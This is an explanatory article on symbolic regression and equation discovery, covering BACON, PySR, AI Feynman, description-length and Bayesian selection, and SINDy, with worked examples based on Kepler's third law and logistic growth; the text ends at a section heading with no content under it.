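# Symbolic regression and equation discovery as routes to human-legible scientific theories

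## What equation discovery is and what counts as a result

Equation discovery is the search for explicit laws in data. A program takes measurements and returns something a person can write on a page: a formula, a differential equation (which relates quantities to their own rates of change) or a short program. Symbolic regression is the part of this task that deals with formulas. It searches for a mathematical expression that fits the data, varying the form of the expression as well as its constants. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, list applications including the deformation of metals, the profiles of dark-matter halos and fast substitutes for slow cosmological simulations.

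In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the form of the equation and the computer finds only the constants. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form too. Makke and Chawla (2024), in *Interpretable scientific discovery with symbolic regression*, illustrate the difference with the force F between two electric charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance r. An analyst might assume that F is a constant plus some multiple of each of the three inputs. The fitted equation is easy to read, but its form is wrong, and no choice of constants can fix it. A neural network would probably predict F very well, but its rule is a long nest of weighted sums that a person cannot practically read, which makes it a black-box model. A symbolic regression program should ideally return kq₁q₂/r², which is Coulomb's law.

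That formula is legible in the sense that a trained person can read it, work it through by hand, connect it to known quantities and criticise it. Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) go further in *Automated Scientific Discovery*, holding that a model hardly qualifies as scientific if researchers cannot communicate it to one another. But users do not always need legibility. Bartlett and colleagues concede that a deep neural network may be the better tool when only predictive accuracy matters, or when a great many interrelated inputs matter.

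### Three planets and four formulas

A small example shows most of how equation discovery works. The task is to find a formula that gives a planet's orbital period T from its mean distance a from the Sun. Mercury's distance is 0.387 astronomical units (one unit, or AU, is the mean distance from the Earth to the Sun) and its period is 0.241 years. For the Earth both numbers are 1. For Jupiter they are 5.203 AU and 11.86 years. These values, and those for the other planets below, come from *Table: Solar-System Planets*, a page of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV).

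The least-squares straight line is T = 2.475a − 1.070, which gives Mercury an impossible period of −0.11 years. A quadratic polynomial has three free constants, so it can fit any three such points exactly, and T = 0.2794a² + 0.8506a − 0.1300 fits these. The third candidate is T = a^1.5, the distance multiplied by its own square root. It gives periods of 0.241, 1 and 11.868 years, and its largest error is about three days in Jupiter's twelve-year orbit.

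Symbolic regression programs usually treat a formula as an expression tree, in which the inner nodes are operators and the leaves are variables and constants. The usual measure of complexity is the number of nodes, which lets us compare the candidates on simplicity as well as error. The tree for a^1.5 has three nodes: the power operator at the top and two leaves below it, a and 1.5. The straight line, 2.475a − 1.070, has five: a minus sign, a multiplication sign, the two constants and the variable a. The quadratic has nine even in its most compact form, (0.2794a + 0.8506)a − 0.1300. The table adds the simplest guess, T = a, and two planets that were not used in the fitting.

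| Formula | Nodes | Typical error on the three planets (root mean square, years) | Saturn (true period 29.46 years) | Neptune (true period 164.79 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 3.84 | 9.54 | 30.07 |
| T = a^1.5 | 3 | 0.005 | 29.45 | 164.88 |
| T = 2.475a − 1.070 | 5 | 0.31 | 22.5 | 73.4 |
| T = 0.2794a² + 0.8506a − 0.1300 | 9 | 0 | 33.4 | 278.1 |

The straight line can be discarded because a^1.5 is both simpler and more accurate. No candidate beats any of the other three on both counts, so those three form the Pareto front. Many programs return the whole front and leave the choice to the user. The front alone doesn't show whether a^1.5 or the quadratic is right, because the quadratic fits these data better but is more complex. A program that must choose needs a way to weigh error against complexity. One common measure is description length, the number of bits needed to state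 a formula together with the errors it leaves.

New data distinguish the two formulas much faster. For Mars, which lies between the fitted planets, the quadratic's predicted period is only 3.5 percent off. For Neptune, almost six times as far from the Sun as Jupiter, its prediction is 69 percent too long, while a^1.5 is accurate to within a tenth of a percent. Neptune provides an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs outside the range or conditions of the fitted data. Such a test is much harder to pass than one on held-back points from the same range, and a perfect score on the fitted points doesn't show whether a formula will pass it.

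Units give a further check. An equation is dimensionally consistent if both sides have the same units. T = a^1.5 is not, because it has years on the left and AU to the power 1.5 on the right. The full equation is T = ka^1.5, where k equals 1 if T is in years and a is in AU. In days and kilometres, k would have a different value, but its units would still be time divided by distance to the power 1.5. Requiring consistency rules out nonsense such as adding a distance to a time, and it can greatly shrink the search. It does not rule out the quadratic, because its three fitted constants can take whatever units put every term in years.

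### Fitting formula, empirical law, mechanism

Researchers apply the word "discovery" to three different products. The most modest is a compact fitting formula, such as the quadratic above, which reproduces numbers over some range but isn't claimed to hold beyond it. Such formulas can be very useful. An emulator, for example, is a short expression that replaces a computationally demanding simulation, and it needs to be accurate only where people will use it. But a fitting formula can mislead people who treat it as more than a fit. Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* describes the eighteenth-century Titius–Bode rule, which gives the planets' distances from the Sun in AU as 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. The rule works fairly well out to Uranus (19.6 AU against a true 19.19), including for the dwarf planet Ceres, but it gives 38.8 AU for Neptune,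 whose true distance is 30.07 AU.

An empirical law is a regularity that holds across a whole class of cases, including cases that weren't used to find it. Johannes Kepler published his third law, T = a^1.5, in 1619, where T is a planet's orbital period in years and a is its average distance from the Sun in AU. It also holds for Uranus and Neptune, which astronomers had not yet discovered. But the law doesn't explain why distant planets move more slowly, so it doesn't indicate where it will stop working. Strobel's *Planet Tables* lists Jupiter's moon Callisto as orbiting at 1,882,700 kilometres (0.0126 AU) with a period of 16.69 days, whereas Kepler's formula gives about half a day.

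Isaac Newton supplied the mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions that produce the regularity. Bodies attract one another with a force that depends on their masses and their distance, and from this Newton could derive a corrected version of Kepler's law. In years, AU and solar masses, the period is a^1.5 divided by the square root of M, the combined mass of the two bodies. Kepler didn't need M because it is very nearly 1 for a planet, but for Callisto it is essentially the mass of Jupiter. *Astronomical Data*, by Ling, Sanny and Moebs, gives the Sun's mass as 333,000 Earths and Jupiter's as 318, so Callisto's period should be about 32.4 times what Kepler's formula gives, or 16.69 days. The correction also improves the original fit, since Jupiter adds roughly a thousandth to the mass of the Sun, which lowers its predicted period from 11.868 to 11.862 years, within rounding of the measured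 11.86. The quadratic had matched that figure exactly, but there was no physical reason for the match.

The boundary between law and mechanism is blurry. In *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, Langley and Zytkow (1988) describe a continuum from description to explanation, with the ideal gas law (which relates pressure, volume and temperature) near one end and the kinetic theory of gases (which describes colliding particles) near the other. The evidence in later sections is still best sorted by this distinction. A program that finds a formula that fits well is useful, but this is weak evidence that it can find laws, and weaker still that it can find mechanisms.

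The distinction applies to black-box models too. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on planetary orbits and then adapted it to predict forces. Symbolic regression on those predictions produced a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model given the true state of each system, so symbolic regression was not at fault. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), traced the outcome partly to how many past positions the network could use. It learned to fit the curve of the orbit when it had a long history, but learned something close to Newton's dynamics, in which two successive positions are enough to determine the next, when it had only the last two positions.

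### From BACON to language models

The field is about fifty years old. One of its earliest programs, which Donald Gerwin described in 1974, looked for familiar patterns in ten noisy points, subtracted a function that matched, and repeated the process on what remained. It handled one input variable. The BACON programs, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon and others, were more general and relied on three rules. If two quantities rise together, BACON forms their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it forms their product. If a quantity is nearly constant, it proposes as a law that the quantity is constant. On the three planets above, a and T rise together, so the program computes a/T, which falls from 1.61 to 0.44 as a increases. It then multiplies a by a/T to get a²/T, which rises from 0.62 to 2.28 as a/T falls. Multiplying a/T by a²/T gives a³/T²,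 which is nearly constant at 0.998, 1 and 1.001, as Kepler's third law states. Langley reported in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that one version also recovered forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law, among others.

It is debatable how much these rediscoveries prove. Heeffer points out that the first version of BACON worked from invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, and that a quadratic also fits those points exactly. Heeffer suspects that the designers set up the rules to find Kepler's answer. That seems a little strong, since ratios and products are natural things to try and the quadratic is the more complicated formula by node count, but three perfect points are not enough to distinguish the two. Heeffer also doubts that Kepler worked this way. Kepler had the data for seventeen years, and probably tried proportions suggested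 by geometry and music until one agreed with the observations. People can, however, find the law from the numbers alone, as four of fourteen subjects did in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) when given unlabelled columns of distances and periods. Like BACON, those subjects did not have to decide which two variables to examine.

Symbolic regression developed separately alongside this work. In the early 1990s the computer scientist John Koza applied genetic programming to the problem. This method keeps a population of expression trees, swaps branches between the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) made it widely known. Schmidt and Lipson filmed laboratory devices, including a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another, whose motion can be chaotic), and searched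 the tracked motion for conserved quantities. Because expressions like sin²x + cos²x are constant for any data, they required a candidate to predict how one variable changes relative to another. After about 30 hours on 32 processor cores, the search found the formula for the double pendulum's total energy. The formula sat at a "cliff" on the Pareto front, where accuracy jumps and further complexity adds little. In November 2009 Schmidt and Lipson released their software for free as Eureqa, which more than 80,000 people downloaded and which later became a commercial product.

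Schmidt and Lipson's own account makes it hard to fully accept their claim that their algorithm worked without any prior knowledge of physics. They picked the final equation for each system by hand from about ten that the search returned, and their choice of variables affected the kind of law it found, with velocities leading to energy laws and accelerations to equations of motion. Hillar and Sommer (2012) raised a more serious objection in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They proved that the published scoring rule gives every formula the same score when applied to systems with more than two variables, so it could not have guided any search. They also argued that the rule Schmidt and Lipson probably did use already contains a consequence of classical mechanics. If so, the program still succeeded in finding the particular energy formula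 of a particular device, but it relied on prior knowledge of physics to determine what kind of formula to look for.

Many new methods have appeared since 2016. SINDy (2016) builds differential equations by selecting a few terms from a long list of candidates. AI Feynman (2020) uses neural networks to break a problem into smaller ones, and PySR (2023) is a fast, popular method that builds on genetic programming. Other groups train transformers to write an equation directly from a dataset, or use large language models to propose and revise candidates. In *SymbolicLM* (2026), a language model trained specifically for symbolic regression recovered the exact form, apart from constants, of 57.98 percent of the equations in a physics benchmark.

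A score like that raises the question of whether these methods find true laws or only formulas that fit the data. Three other questions are whether people can read what the programs return, how much accuracy is lost by requiring a legible answer, and whether an AI system that writes down its theories is easier to oversee.

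## How programs search for a formula that fits

Finding the form of an equation is much harder than fitting its constants. A program can adjust a constant gradually in whichever direction lowers the error, but it can't gradually change a plus sign into a logarithm. The number of candidates also grows exponentially with length. Eight symbols, such as a variable, a constant and six operators, can fill ten places in about a billion ways. Most of those strings are not valid formulas, but every extra place multiplies the total by eight. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, notes that the problem is NP-hard even for data with few variables, so there is probably no method that solves every case quickly. Programs therefore have to leave most possible formulas unexamined, and they differ mainly in which ones they skip.

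### Genetic programming and PySR

PySR, Cranmer's genetic programming system, starts by default with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random expression trees. Each tree starts with three nodes, as in a + 3.2. Within each population, PySR then repeats a short cycle:

1. It draws 12 trees at random and ranks them by error, with a penalty for belonging to a size that has recently been common. The best tree wins nine times in ten. Otherwise PySR removes it and chooses among the rest in the same way.
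2. It copies the winner and makes a random change (a mutation). This may alter a constant, swap one operator for another, add or delete a branch, or start a new tree. About one time in a hundred, PySR instead takes two winners and swaps branches between them (a crossover).
3. It decides whether to keep a mutation. A mutation that makes the fit worse can survive, but this becomes less likely as the round goes on.
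4. It puts the result in the place of the population's oldest tree. Removing the oldest rather than the worst helps to stop one early success from taking over.

After 300,000 of these changes, PySR simplifies the trees algebraically and fits their constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It doesn't simplify more often because the search sometimes reaches useful formulas through redundant ones. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but one more mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y. Finally, some trees migrate between populations, and the best formulas found so far re-enter the search.

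This method can easily reach Kepler's law, T = a^1.5. If the starting population contains a + 3.2, a single mutation can turn the addition into a power, a^3.2, and the optimiser then adjusts the exponent to 1.5.

Other formulas are much harder to reach. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) explain in *AI Feynman* that a more accurate formula isn't necessarily closer in form to the true one. If the true formula is a ratio, its numerator and denominator may each fit the data badly alone, so the search may discard both before combining them. Meanwhile, a wrong but fairly accurate formula can fill the population. Keeping separate populations and occasionally accepting worse formulas reduce this risk, but the user doesn't know how much remains.

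Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a test on 100,000 noise-free points from the standard bell curve, e^(−x²/2)/√(2π). An exhaustive search found the curve as a formula of seven nodes. Of the five other programs tested, including PySR, only one found it, in a longer version with eleven nodes. The test shows that a heuristic search can miss a short, exact formula even when the data are perfect. Desmond concludes more broadly that most symbolic regression algorithms fail even on very simple problems, but one dataset is too little evidence for that, and Udrescu and Tegmark report that their own program solved the same curve in 16 seconds.

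PySR returns a Pareto front, and the user can pick a formula from it or let the program choose. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) describes the score the program can use, which is the fall in the logarithm of the error for each added node. The score is meant to find the point on the front where accuracy jumps. It would work badly on the three planets of the previous section. T = a^1.5 gets a high score, but the quadratic has zero error. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the quadratic's score is infinite and the program would choose it.

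Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, found a related failure with PySR's default settings. They generated data from a constant, 31, plus random noise, using 10 to 1,000 points and four noise levels. PySR chose a needlessly complex formula every time. The constant can never be the cliff, where error drops sharply, because there is no simpler formula for it to improve on. The failure was in selection rather than search, since the constant was at the simplest end of the Pareto front and a user who read the whole front could have picked it.

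PySR's users strongly influence the answer when they choose the input variables, the operators, the maximum formula size and the measure of error. They can also forbid combinations such as a sine inside a sine, limit an exponent to three nodes, or change how much each operator adds to a formula's complexity score. Cranmer argues that the simplest formula is the one its user finds easiest to interpret, so a function that is routine in particle physics may deserve a low score there and a high one in fluid dynamics. If the user allows only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, PySR can only approximate T = a^1.5, and the output contains no warning that an operator was missing.

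### AI Feynman

Udrescu and Tegmark's program, AI Feynman, exploits structure that formulas in physics tend to have. It breaks a problem into smaller ones, then solves those by fitting polynomials or by testing every string of symbols in order of length.

AI Feynman first uses units to simplify the problem. Newton's law, for example, gives the gravitational force between two bodies in terms of nine quantities: the constant G, two masses and six position coordinates. Because the units must balance, the program can replace these with six unitless ratios, such as m₂/m₁, and divide the force by a combination of G, m₁ and x₁ that has units of force. This step requires a table of units but no data.

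The next steps require values of the unknown function at points that nobody measured. For example, to test whether a force depends only on the distance between two positions, the program has to shift both positions by the same amount and see if the force changes. The dataset will rarely contain both the original point and the shifted one, so AI Feynman trains a neural network on the data and tests the network instead. If shifting two variables together doesn't change the output, the program replaces them with their difference. It makes similar tests for sums, products and ratios. Each success removes one variable, and the whole procedure restarts on the smaller problem.

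The network also shows whether a function is separable, meaning that it splits into parts with no variables in common. A function f(x₁, x₂) is a product of two such parts if, for fixed reference values c₁ and c₂,

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) × f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

at every point. Take the pull of a mass m at distance r, in units where G is 1, so that the hidden formula is m/r². Let the reference values be m = 3 and r = 2. At the point m = 5, r = 4, the network should give 5/16, or 0.3125. The right-hand side is f(5, 2) × f(3, 4) / f(3, 2), which is 1.25 × 0.1875 / 0.75, and this is also 0.3125. If the hidden formula were m + r², the two sides would be 21 and about 24.4, and the test would fail.

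Because the test succeeds, AI Feynman can treat the two variables separately. With r held at 2, the data follow m/4, a straight line. Dividing the original data by m/4 leaves 4/r², which becomes a simple polynomial when inverted. Multiplying the two answers gives m/r². In the full gravitational problem, the program found two shift symmetries, separated the ratio of the masses from the positions, and solved both parts as polynomials.

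In 2020, Udrescu and Tegmark reported that AI Feynman solved all 100 of their test equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while Schmidt and Lipson's Eureqa solved 71. They had adjusted their program on those equations, so a fairer test is the set of 20 harder ones they selected after its settings were final. AI Feynman solved 90 percent of these and Eureqa 15 percent. Both sets consisted of known physics formulas with clean data, and unit analysis helped with most of the first 100. On a collection of rather arbitrary formulas, which mostly lack symmetries and separable parts, AI Feynman solved only 66.7 percent.

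One of its two failures on the harder set resulted from seemingly minor choices of units and symbols. The equation, from a textbook on electromagnetism, contained a factor of 4π because of the units that Udrescu and Tegmark had used. Their alphabet of symbols had π but no 4, so this factor alone took seven symbols, and the brute-force search would have needed about 100 times the age of the universe. Writing the equation with Coulomb's constant would have removed the factor, and adding a symbol for squaring would have shortened the rest enough for a quick solution. The only constant the original program could fit was one that multiplied the whole formula or was added to it. It could have found Kepler's law as a√a, but not a law with an exponent of 1.37.

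A successor, *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020), looks for more general kinds of structure, returns a Pareto front and typically tolerates far more noise. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) lists dependence on expert preparation of the data, especially the choice of coordinates, as a continuing limitation. Coordinates matter because a pattern can be simple in one system and very complicated in another. For example, the orbit of Mars has a short formula if the Sun is at the origin, but not if the Earth is.

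### Exhaustive search and description length

The exhaustive program of Bartlett and colleagues avoids missing a formula by trying all of them, up to a fixed number of nodes. It first lists the possible tree shapes. For example, if each node can have zero, one or two branches, four nodes have 81 conceivable branching patterns, but only four of these form a complete tree. The program then fills each shape with every suitable combination of symbols. With one variable, a fitted constant, the four arithmetic operators, inversion and powers, this gives 5.2 million formulas of up to ten nodes.

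Many of these are duplicates. θ + x is the same as x + θ, where θ is a constant to be fitted. θx and x/θ give the same set of lines, because the fitted θ in one is the reciprocal of the fitted θ in the other. And θ₀ + θ₁ + x has one constant too many. Removing the duplicates leaves 134,234 formulas, and the program fits the constants in the 119,861 that have any. A fit can get stuck at a poor value, so the program tries up to 30 random starting points for each formula.

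To rank the results, Bartlett and colleagues use description length. Imagine sending a dataset to someone by first sending a formula and then sending the errors it leaves. A formula that is too simple leaves large errors, which take a lot of information to state. A formula that is too complicated takes a lot of information itself. The best formula makes the whole message shortest. Its length is

L = −log P(D|θ̂) + k log n − (p/2) log 3 + Σ log cⱼ + Σ [½ log Iᵢᵢ + log |θ̂ᵢ|]

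where the logarithms are natural, so that the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The terms have the following meanings:

- **−log P(D|θ̂)** is the cost of the errors. P(D|θ̂) is the probability of the data D if the formula is true and its constants have their best-fitting values, θ̂. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, this cost rises with the square of each error divided by the measurement's uncertainty.
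- **k log n** is the cost of the formula's structure. The tree has k nodes, and each node holds one of the n different symbols that the formula uses.
- **Σ log cⱼ** is the cost of any whole numbers cⱼ that appear when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 2 in 2x when it rewrites x + x.
- **½ log Iᵢᵢ + log |θ̂ᵢ|** is the cost of each fitted constant. Iᵢᵢ measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the constant moves away from its best value. A constant that must be exact needs more digits, and so does a large one.
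- **−(p/2) log 3** tidies up the cost of the p constants. Each needs log 2 to state its sign, but rounding it by the best amount, √(12/Iᵢᵢ), saves ½ log 12. Together these come to −½ log 3.

This example applies the formula to the three planets, assuming an uncertainty of 0.01 years in each period and treating the exponent in Kepler's law as a fitted constant. The table omits a part of the error cost that is identical for both formulas.

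| Cost in nats | a^θ, with θ ≈ 1.5 | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Structure | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| Constants | 7.4 | 14.2 |
| Total | 10.7 | 26.7 |

Both formulas fit within the uncertainty, so the quadratic gains almost nothing from its perfect fit, and it is penalized for having six more nodes and two more constants. The straight line would incur a penalty of more than 1,400 nats for its errors alone. The program can produce this ranking without the evidence from Neptune, which agrees with it.

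Exhaustive search is severely limited in the kinds of formula it can find. The 2022 version accepts only one input variable, which excludes Coulomb's law, with its two charges and a distance. Searching formulas of up to ten nodes takes about 200 processor-hours, and Desmond estimates that even vastly more computing power would add only about one node. A more efficient version that Desmond was planning in 2025 would reach about 13 nodes and handle several variables. Within those limits, the program is guaranteed to find the best formula only if it has fitted every constant properly, and only among formulas built from the operators that the user selected. Adding operators increases the number of formulas at each size, but lowers the largest size that the program can search.

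Description length removes the need to choose a separate penalty for complexity, but the ranking still depends on other choices, such as which operators to include. A formula's structure takes fewer bits to describe if the operator list contains the right function, since tan x has fewer nodes than sin x / cos x. Desmond gives a more extreme case from a search for a formula in cosmology, where there were only three measured numbers to test the candidates against. The formula with the shortest description was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which has few nodes and very few different symbols, but which a physicist would be unlikely to propose.

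### The Bayesian machine scientist

It would be natural to prefer formulas that look like ones scientists already use. The Bayesian machine scientist, a program that Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and others introduced in 2020, builds this preference into its score. It starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives a formula before seeing any data. The prior comes from a large collection of published formulas, and depends on how often each operator appears in them:

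P(m) ∝ exp[−Σ (αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²)]

Here m is the formula, nₒ is the number of times the operator o appears in it, and the sum runs over all operators. αₒ and βₒ are set so that formulas drawn from the prior contain each operator about as often as the published formulas do, with about the same variation. Including an operator that is rare in the literature therefore makes a formula less probable.

Next, Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data. The resulting probability, called the posterior, is proportional to P(D|m) × P(m), where P(D|m) is the probability of the data under the formula, averaged over the possible values of its constants. That average is hard to calculate exactly, so the program uses an approximation. The negative logarithm of the posterior, apart from a quantity that is the same for every formula, is then

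L ≈ −log P(D|m, θ̂) + ½(p + 1) log N − log P(m)

where N is the number of data points and p is again the number of fitted constants. The extra 1 is for the unknown level of noise, which the program also has to estimate.

This is a description length too. The first term is the length needed to encode the errors, as before. The second is the length for the constants, and it resembles the exhaustive program's term for them because Iᵢᵢ usually grows in proportion to the number of data points. The last term, −log P(m), is the length for the structure, where the exhaustive program has k log n + Σ log cⱼ. The formula with the shortest description is therefore also the most probable, provided that the encoding lengths and the prior match. On this reading, the 16-nat difference between Kepler's law and the quadratic makes Kepler's law about eight million times as probable.

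The program explores formulas by sampling. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2023) describes the possible moves. From θ₀x₁, for example, the program might change an operator to get θ₀ + x₁, add a term to get θ₀x₁ + x₂, or replace a branch to get θ₀ exp(x₂). It then decides whether to accept the new formula using the Metropolis rule, a standard method in statistical physics. In the rule's simplest form, the program always accepts a formula with a shorter description and sometimes accepts one with a longer description. The chance of acceptance is 37 percent if the description is one nat longer and about 1 in 22,000 if it is ten nats longer. In the long run, the program visits each formula in proportion to its posterior probability.

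Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that this approach is the best possible on average. That holds only if the prior matches the way true formulas arise, which nobody knows. They also show that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, so the score will select the true formula given unlimited data. With limited data, they show that no method can identify the true formula above a certain level of noise. These guarantees apply to the score and don't ensure that the search will find the best formula. A sampler can spend a long time around one group of formulas without reaching a better group, so a finite run can miss the best formula, as PySR can.

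The user still chooses the variables and operators, and chooses a set of published formulas instead of a complexity penalty. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo accept that the form of their prior is somewhat arbitrary, but point out that it is at least explicit. In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023) point out that the prior counts operators but ignores how they are arranged. It therefore gives sin(x₀) + sin(x₁) and sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) the same probability, although sums of sines are common in physics and nested sines are rare. Their alternative uses a technique from language modelling to learn which operators tend to appear inside which others. When Desmond used a prior of this kind, trained on formulas from the relevant literature, the tower of exponentials no longer ranked first. It was replaced by θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²) with one list of operators and by θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with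 another. These look more like physics, but the data had not changed, so the differences in ranking came from the prior and the operators.

When several formulas are about equally probable given the data, sampling shows this, whereas a program that returns only one formula hides it. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend averaging the predictions of many sampled formulas in such cases. This should improve predictions, but a person can't read an average over a thousand formulas as a law. The sampled formulas can also be used to look for causes. In *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026) score each candidate variable as a possible cause of a quantity by the share of sampled formulas for that quantity that contain the variable. They report that this is competitive with specialised methods for finding causes, and often better. The score needs careful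 interpretation, since a variable can help to predict a quantity without causing it.

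## Finding equations of change by sparse regression

Many scientific laws describe how fast something changes. The methods of the previous section can look for such laws by treating the rate of change as the quantity to predict, but SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is usually much faster. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) assumes that the equation is a sum of a few terms, each multiplied by a constant. The user lists the candidate terms, and the program finds which belong. It can do this by fitting the constants with linear regression, because a term whose constant is zero drops out of the equation.

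### Logistic growth from five points

The logistic equation, dx/dt = x − x², describes a population that grows almost exponentially while it is small and levels off at a maximum size, here 1. Suppose that we don't know this law, but do know that populations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 grow at rates of 0.09, 0.21, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09. SINDy has four steps:

1. Estimate the rate of change at each data point. The example starts with these rates.
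2. Calculate every candidate term at every point. With a library of 1, x and x², the point x = 0.3 gives 1, 0.3 and 0.09. The results form a matrix, Θ(X), with a row for each point and a column for each term.
3. Use least squares to find the coefficients Ξ that come closest to satisfying dX/dt = Θ(X)Ξ.
4. Set every coefficient smaller than a chosen threshold to zero, refit the others, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

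The first three points give these equations:

0.09 = ξ₀ + 0.1ξ₁ + 0.01ξ₂

0.21 = ξ₀ + 0.3ξ₁ + 0.09ξ₂

0.25 = ξ₀ + 0.5ξ₁ + 0.25ξ₂

Subtracting each equation from the next leaves 0.12 = 0.2ξ₁ + 0.08ξ₂ and 0.04 = 0.2ξ₁ + 0.16ξ₂. Subtracting again gives ξ₂ = −1, so ξ₁ = 1 and ξ₀ = 0. The other two points fit these values, and the program returns dx/dt = x − x².

Real rates contain errors. The table shows what happens if the rates at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 are slightly too high and those at 0.5 and 0.7 are too low by the same amount. The threshold is 0.1.

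| Error in each rate | First fit | Final equation for dx/dt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x − x² | x − x² |
| 0.02 | 0.050 + 0.766x − 0.786x² | 0.976x − 0.967x² |
| 0.05 | 0.126 + 0.414x − 0.464x² | 0.126 + 0.414x − 0.464x² |

With the smaller error, the threshold removes the false constant, and refitting brings the other coefficients close to their true values. With the larger error, the constant remains, so the equation wrongly implies that a population of zero will grow. The coefficients are this sensitive to error because x and x² rise together (their correlation over these points is 0.97), so a change in one coefficient can largely offset a change in the other.

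In the last row, a threshold of 0.2 would have recovered the correct terms, giving 0.941x − 0.917x², but a threshold of 0.5 would have deleted every term. Brunton and colleagues suggest trying several thresholds and comparing the results on held-back data. The right threshold also depends on the units. If N is the number of individuals and the maximum population is 1,000, the same law is dN/dt = N − 0.001N². A threshold of 0.1 would then delete the second term, leaving an equation for unlimited exponential growth. Rescaling the columns of the library to a common size reduces this problem.

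The method can work very well on good data. Brunton and colleagues tested it on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions from a simplified model of convection. The program had 56 candidate terms for each equation. It selected the seven correct terms across the three equations and found their coefficients to within 0.03 percent. But it had 100,000 time points, and the noise affected only the derivatives, so the values of the candidate terms were exact.

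### Why derivatives are noisy, and what helps

Researchers usually measure x and have to estimate dx/dt from it. Suppose each reading is accurate to within 0.001 and readings are 0.02 time units apart. A standard estimate of the rate at one reading is the next reading minus the previous one, divided by 0.04. The errors in those two readings can add up to 0.002, so the rate can be wrong by 0.05, as in the last row of the table. Measuring twice as often doubles this error, because the same reading error is divided by half the time. Measuring less often reduces it but can miss real changes. Estimating second and higher derivatives, which many partial differential equations contain, amplifies noise even more.

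One remedy is to smooth the data first. Another is the weak form, which avoids differentiating the data at all. The program chooses a smooth bump φ(t) that is zero at both ends of a short time window. It multiplies both sides of the equation by φ and integrates over the window. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from x to φ:

−∫φ′x dt = ξ₀∫φ dt + ξ₁∫φx dt + ξ₂∫φx² dt

The formula for φ is known, so its derivative φ′ is exact. Each window gives one equation for the coefficients, which the program fits and thresholds as before. Positive and negative measurement errors partly cancel in the integrals.

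In *Weak SINDy*, Messenger and Bortz (2020) tested this on four standard systems with 5 or 10 percent noise. The method found the correct terms in each, with coefficient errors below 1 percent. However, they generally set the threshold to a quarter of the smallest true coefficient, which nobody would know in a real application. The integrals also don't remove all the noise. If a reading is x plus noise e, its square averages x² plus the variance of e, so the x² term remains biased however long the window is.

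According to *Overcoming error-in-variable problem in data-driven model discovery by orthogonal distance regression* (2025), the weak form works best when measurements are much more frequent than the changes of interest. It may not be worth using when there is little noise. In simulations of charged dust particles, *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026) found that ordinary SINDy was essentially as good and faster.

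Another problem is that a single fit doesn't show how easily its terms might have changed. Ensembles of fits address this. Fasel, Kutz and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-SINDy*, draw random samples from the data, fit each one, and average the coefficients. They keep a term only if it appears in enough of the fits, for example 60 percent. In another version, each fit uses a random selection of the library's terms. Adding ensembles to the weak form let it tolerate 2.3 times as much noise on average across five partial differential equations. For one reaction–diffusion system with 20 percent noise, the success rate rose from 0 to 99.5 percent. In a separate test on two equations, *Identification of Differential Equations by Dynamics-Guided Weighted Weak Form with Voting* (2025) found that most of the gain came from varying the library.

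A term that appears in most of the fits can still be false. If we repeat the fit in the last row of the logistic table five times, leaving out a different data point each time, the false constant remains in four of the five fits. The fits share most of their data and therefore most of its errors.

Bayesian versions replace the fixed threshold with an estimate of uncertainty. If the errors in the rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, the false constant in the last row is 0.126 ± 0.073, which is compatible with zero, but plain thresholding uses only the 0.126. *BINDy* (2024) samples equations with different numbers of terms, much as the Bayesian machine scientist samples formulas, to estimate how probable each combination of terms is. Sampling can be slow. On 21 years of lynx and hare pelt counts, an earlier Bayesian method took hours, while Fasel and colleagues obtained similar results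 in seconds with an ensemble. *Rapid Bayesian identification of sparse nonlinear dynamics from scarce and noisy data* (2024) offers a faster Bayesian alternative.

Many of these variants still fail under heavy noise. *FoundPDE* (2026), which uses a generative model to find partial differential equations, reports identifying the right terms at noise levels where both ordinary and weak SINDy fail.

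### The right variables and the right terms

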